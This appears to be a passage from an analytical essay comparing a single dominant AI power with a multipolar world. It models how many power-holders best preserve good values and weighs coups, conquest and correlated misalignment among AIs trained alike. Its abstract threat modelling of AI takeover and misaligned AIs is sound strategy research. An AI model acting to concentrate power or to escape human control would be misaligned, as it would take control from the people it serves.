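Spreading power without coordination does nothing for the shared good here. It can even do harm if people's private wants are easier to satisfy, because one ruler would run out of private uses for his money sooner than ten billion people. Coordination is difficult because everyone would like the others to pay. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs will fail if one person refuses, but lowering the threshold to 90 per cent gives each person a reason to hope that enough others will sign.

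Forethought therefore recommends spreading power widely under a government that can collect taxes, and warns against a world of millions of independent states. Such a world government could be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. The recommendation doesn't help if people always spend a fixed fraction of their income on shared goods, as many now seem to, because neither spreading power nor coordination then changes the total spent on them. People could also agree to pursue something harmful, such as punishing wrongdoers far too harshly.

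### How many people should hold power

Trade cannot help the right values if nobody with power holds them. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates how many power-holders are needed for a good chance that at least one holds the right values. In its main model, a few people are "bodhisattvas", who are strongly committed to those values and want to fill the universe with flourishing beings. A few are rivals, who want the same resources for something incompatible. Everyone else is easygoing and mostly cares about what happens nearby. The bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant galaxies equally among themselves, so with *b* bodhisattvas and *r* rivals the future achieves *b*/(*b* + *r*) of its possible value.

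If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, the chance that a group of *N* power-holders includes at least one is 1 − 0.9999<sup>*N*</sup>. That chance is about 1 per cent for a hundred people and 63 per cent for 10,000. The future's average value is lower than that chance, because rivals take some of the resources.

Having more power-holders also raises the chance that one of them is a destroyer, someone willing and able to ruin everything for everyone. A destroyer might start a wasteful race across space or threaten to set off vacuum decay. The table assumes that rivals are as common as bodhisattvas, and the last column adds one destroyer per million people.

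| Power-holders | Chance of at least one bodhisattva | Average value without destroyers | Average value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 50% | 18% |

Most of the gain comes from the first 10,000 or so power-holders. Adding more brings little further gain and eventually a large loss. Rivals matter as much as destroyers. If rivals were a hundred times as common as bodhisattvas, the average value could not exceed about 1 per cent, however many people shared power.

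Other benefits of having more power-holders stop growing at different points. A lone dictator may be surrounded by flatterers, human or artificial, and never hear a good argument against his views. The essay suggests that tens or hundreds of power-holders from different backgrounds would mostly solve this problem, if they talked to each other. Agreements on shared goods may keep improving until there are about a million power-holders.

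Taking everything together, the author estimates that the best number of power-holders is between 10,000 and a million, if they differ from each other as much as randomly chosen people do. This is a reason to worry more about a coup by a small group than about rising inequality among millions of owners.

There are good reasons to distrust these figures, most of which the author gives. Estimates of how common bodhisattvas are range from one person in four to one in a million, and the frequency of destroyers is "a wild guess". The model assumes that value is proportional to resources, and it leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the likelihood that people who seize power are worse than average. Partly for these reasons, the author expects the true optimum to be higher than the models suggest, but also thinks it rather unlikely that one person could ruin everything.

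People who take power together are also likely to be similar. If a hundred employees of one AI company thought so alike that they were equivalent to five independent people, the chance that the group included a bodhisattva would be 0.05 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

The number of power-holders can also differ from the number of AIs. A world republic with eight billion voters is a singleton, but it may have eight billion power-holders. Three rival AIs that each obey a different dictator make a multipolar world with only three power-holders. The model therefore supports sharing power among many people much more clearly than it supports having many AIs. If the AIs themselves held power, the frequencies would depend on how developers had trained them, and estimates based on humans might be useless.

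### Errors that distort the comparison

The two worlds should be compared under the same assumptions about alignment, because success in aligning AIs would improve both and failure would harm both. A common mistake is to compare a good singleton with a bad multipolar world, or the reverse. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment works. If it works, *p* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.8, and if it fails, *p* is 0.05 and *s* is 0.1. The averages are 0.475 for *p* and 0.45 for *s*, a difference too small to be meaningful when the inputs are guesses. Someone who imagines a well-aligned singleton and a crowd of misaligned AIs will instead compare 0.9 with 0.1 and think the question is easy.

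The comparison should also use the share of resources that good agents end up with, not the share they start with. If they start with 40 per cent and a singleton has a 20 per cent chance of being good, the multipolar world looks twice as good. But if their norms slowed their growth for long enough, their share could fall to 5 per cent, and the singleton would then be four times as good. Moral trade could instead raise their share well above 40 per cent.

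The long-run figure also has to include the chance that the multipolar world doesn't last. Suppose *s* would be 0.3 if many powers persisted, but there is an even chance that one of them eventually conquers the rest, and a conqueror would have only a 10 per cent chance of being good. The multipolar world is then worth 0.2 on average.

People also tend to treat rival AIs as independent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue for many AIs on the grounds that some would almost certainly be aligned even if each had only a small chance. If ten AIs each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being good, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one is good. But AIs that learned from the same text, or came from the same developer, may share flaws. If all ten turn out good or bad together, that chance falls to 10 per cent, the same as for a single AI.

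How much similarity between the AIs matters depends on the value of a small share of resources. The average share that goes to good ends is 10 per cent whether the AIs are alike or independent, so if value is proportional to resources, similarity makes no difference on average. If value grows with the square root of resources, the multipolar world is worth about 0.25 when the ten AIs are independent and equally powerful, but only 0.10 when they are either all good or all bad. Similarity most weakens the hope that a minority of good AIs would protect humans, because there would be no such minority if all the AIs turned out the same way.

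Rivals with similar training may also fail to correct each other's mistakes. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that groups make better discoveries than individuals when their members think differently, and that groups whose members think alike tend to settle on an answer too early. Its example is stomach ulcers, which most researchers blamed on excess acid after an influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept pursuing the bacterial theory until the evidence showed that they were right. The paper is about scientific discovery, but the same thing could happen with moral questions. For example, if all the competing AIs had the same blind spot about the suffering of digital minds, they could debate for years without any of them noticing it.
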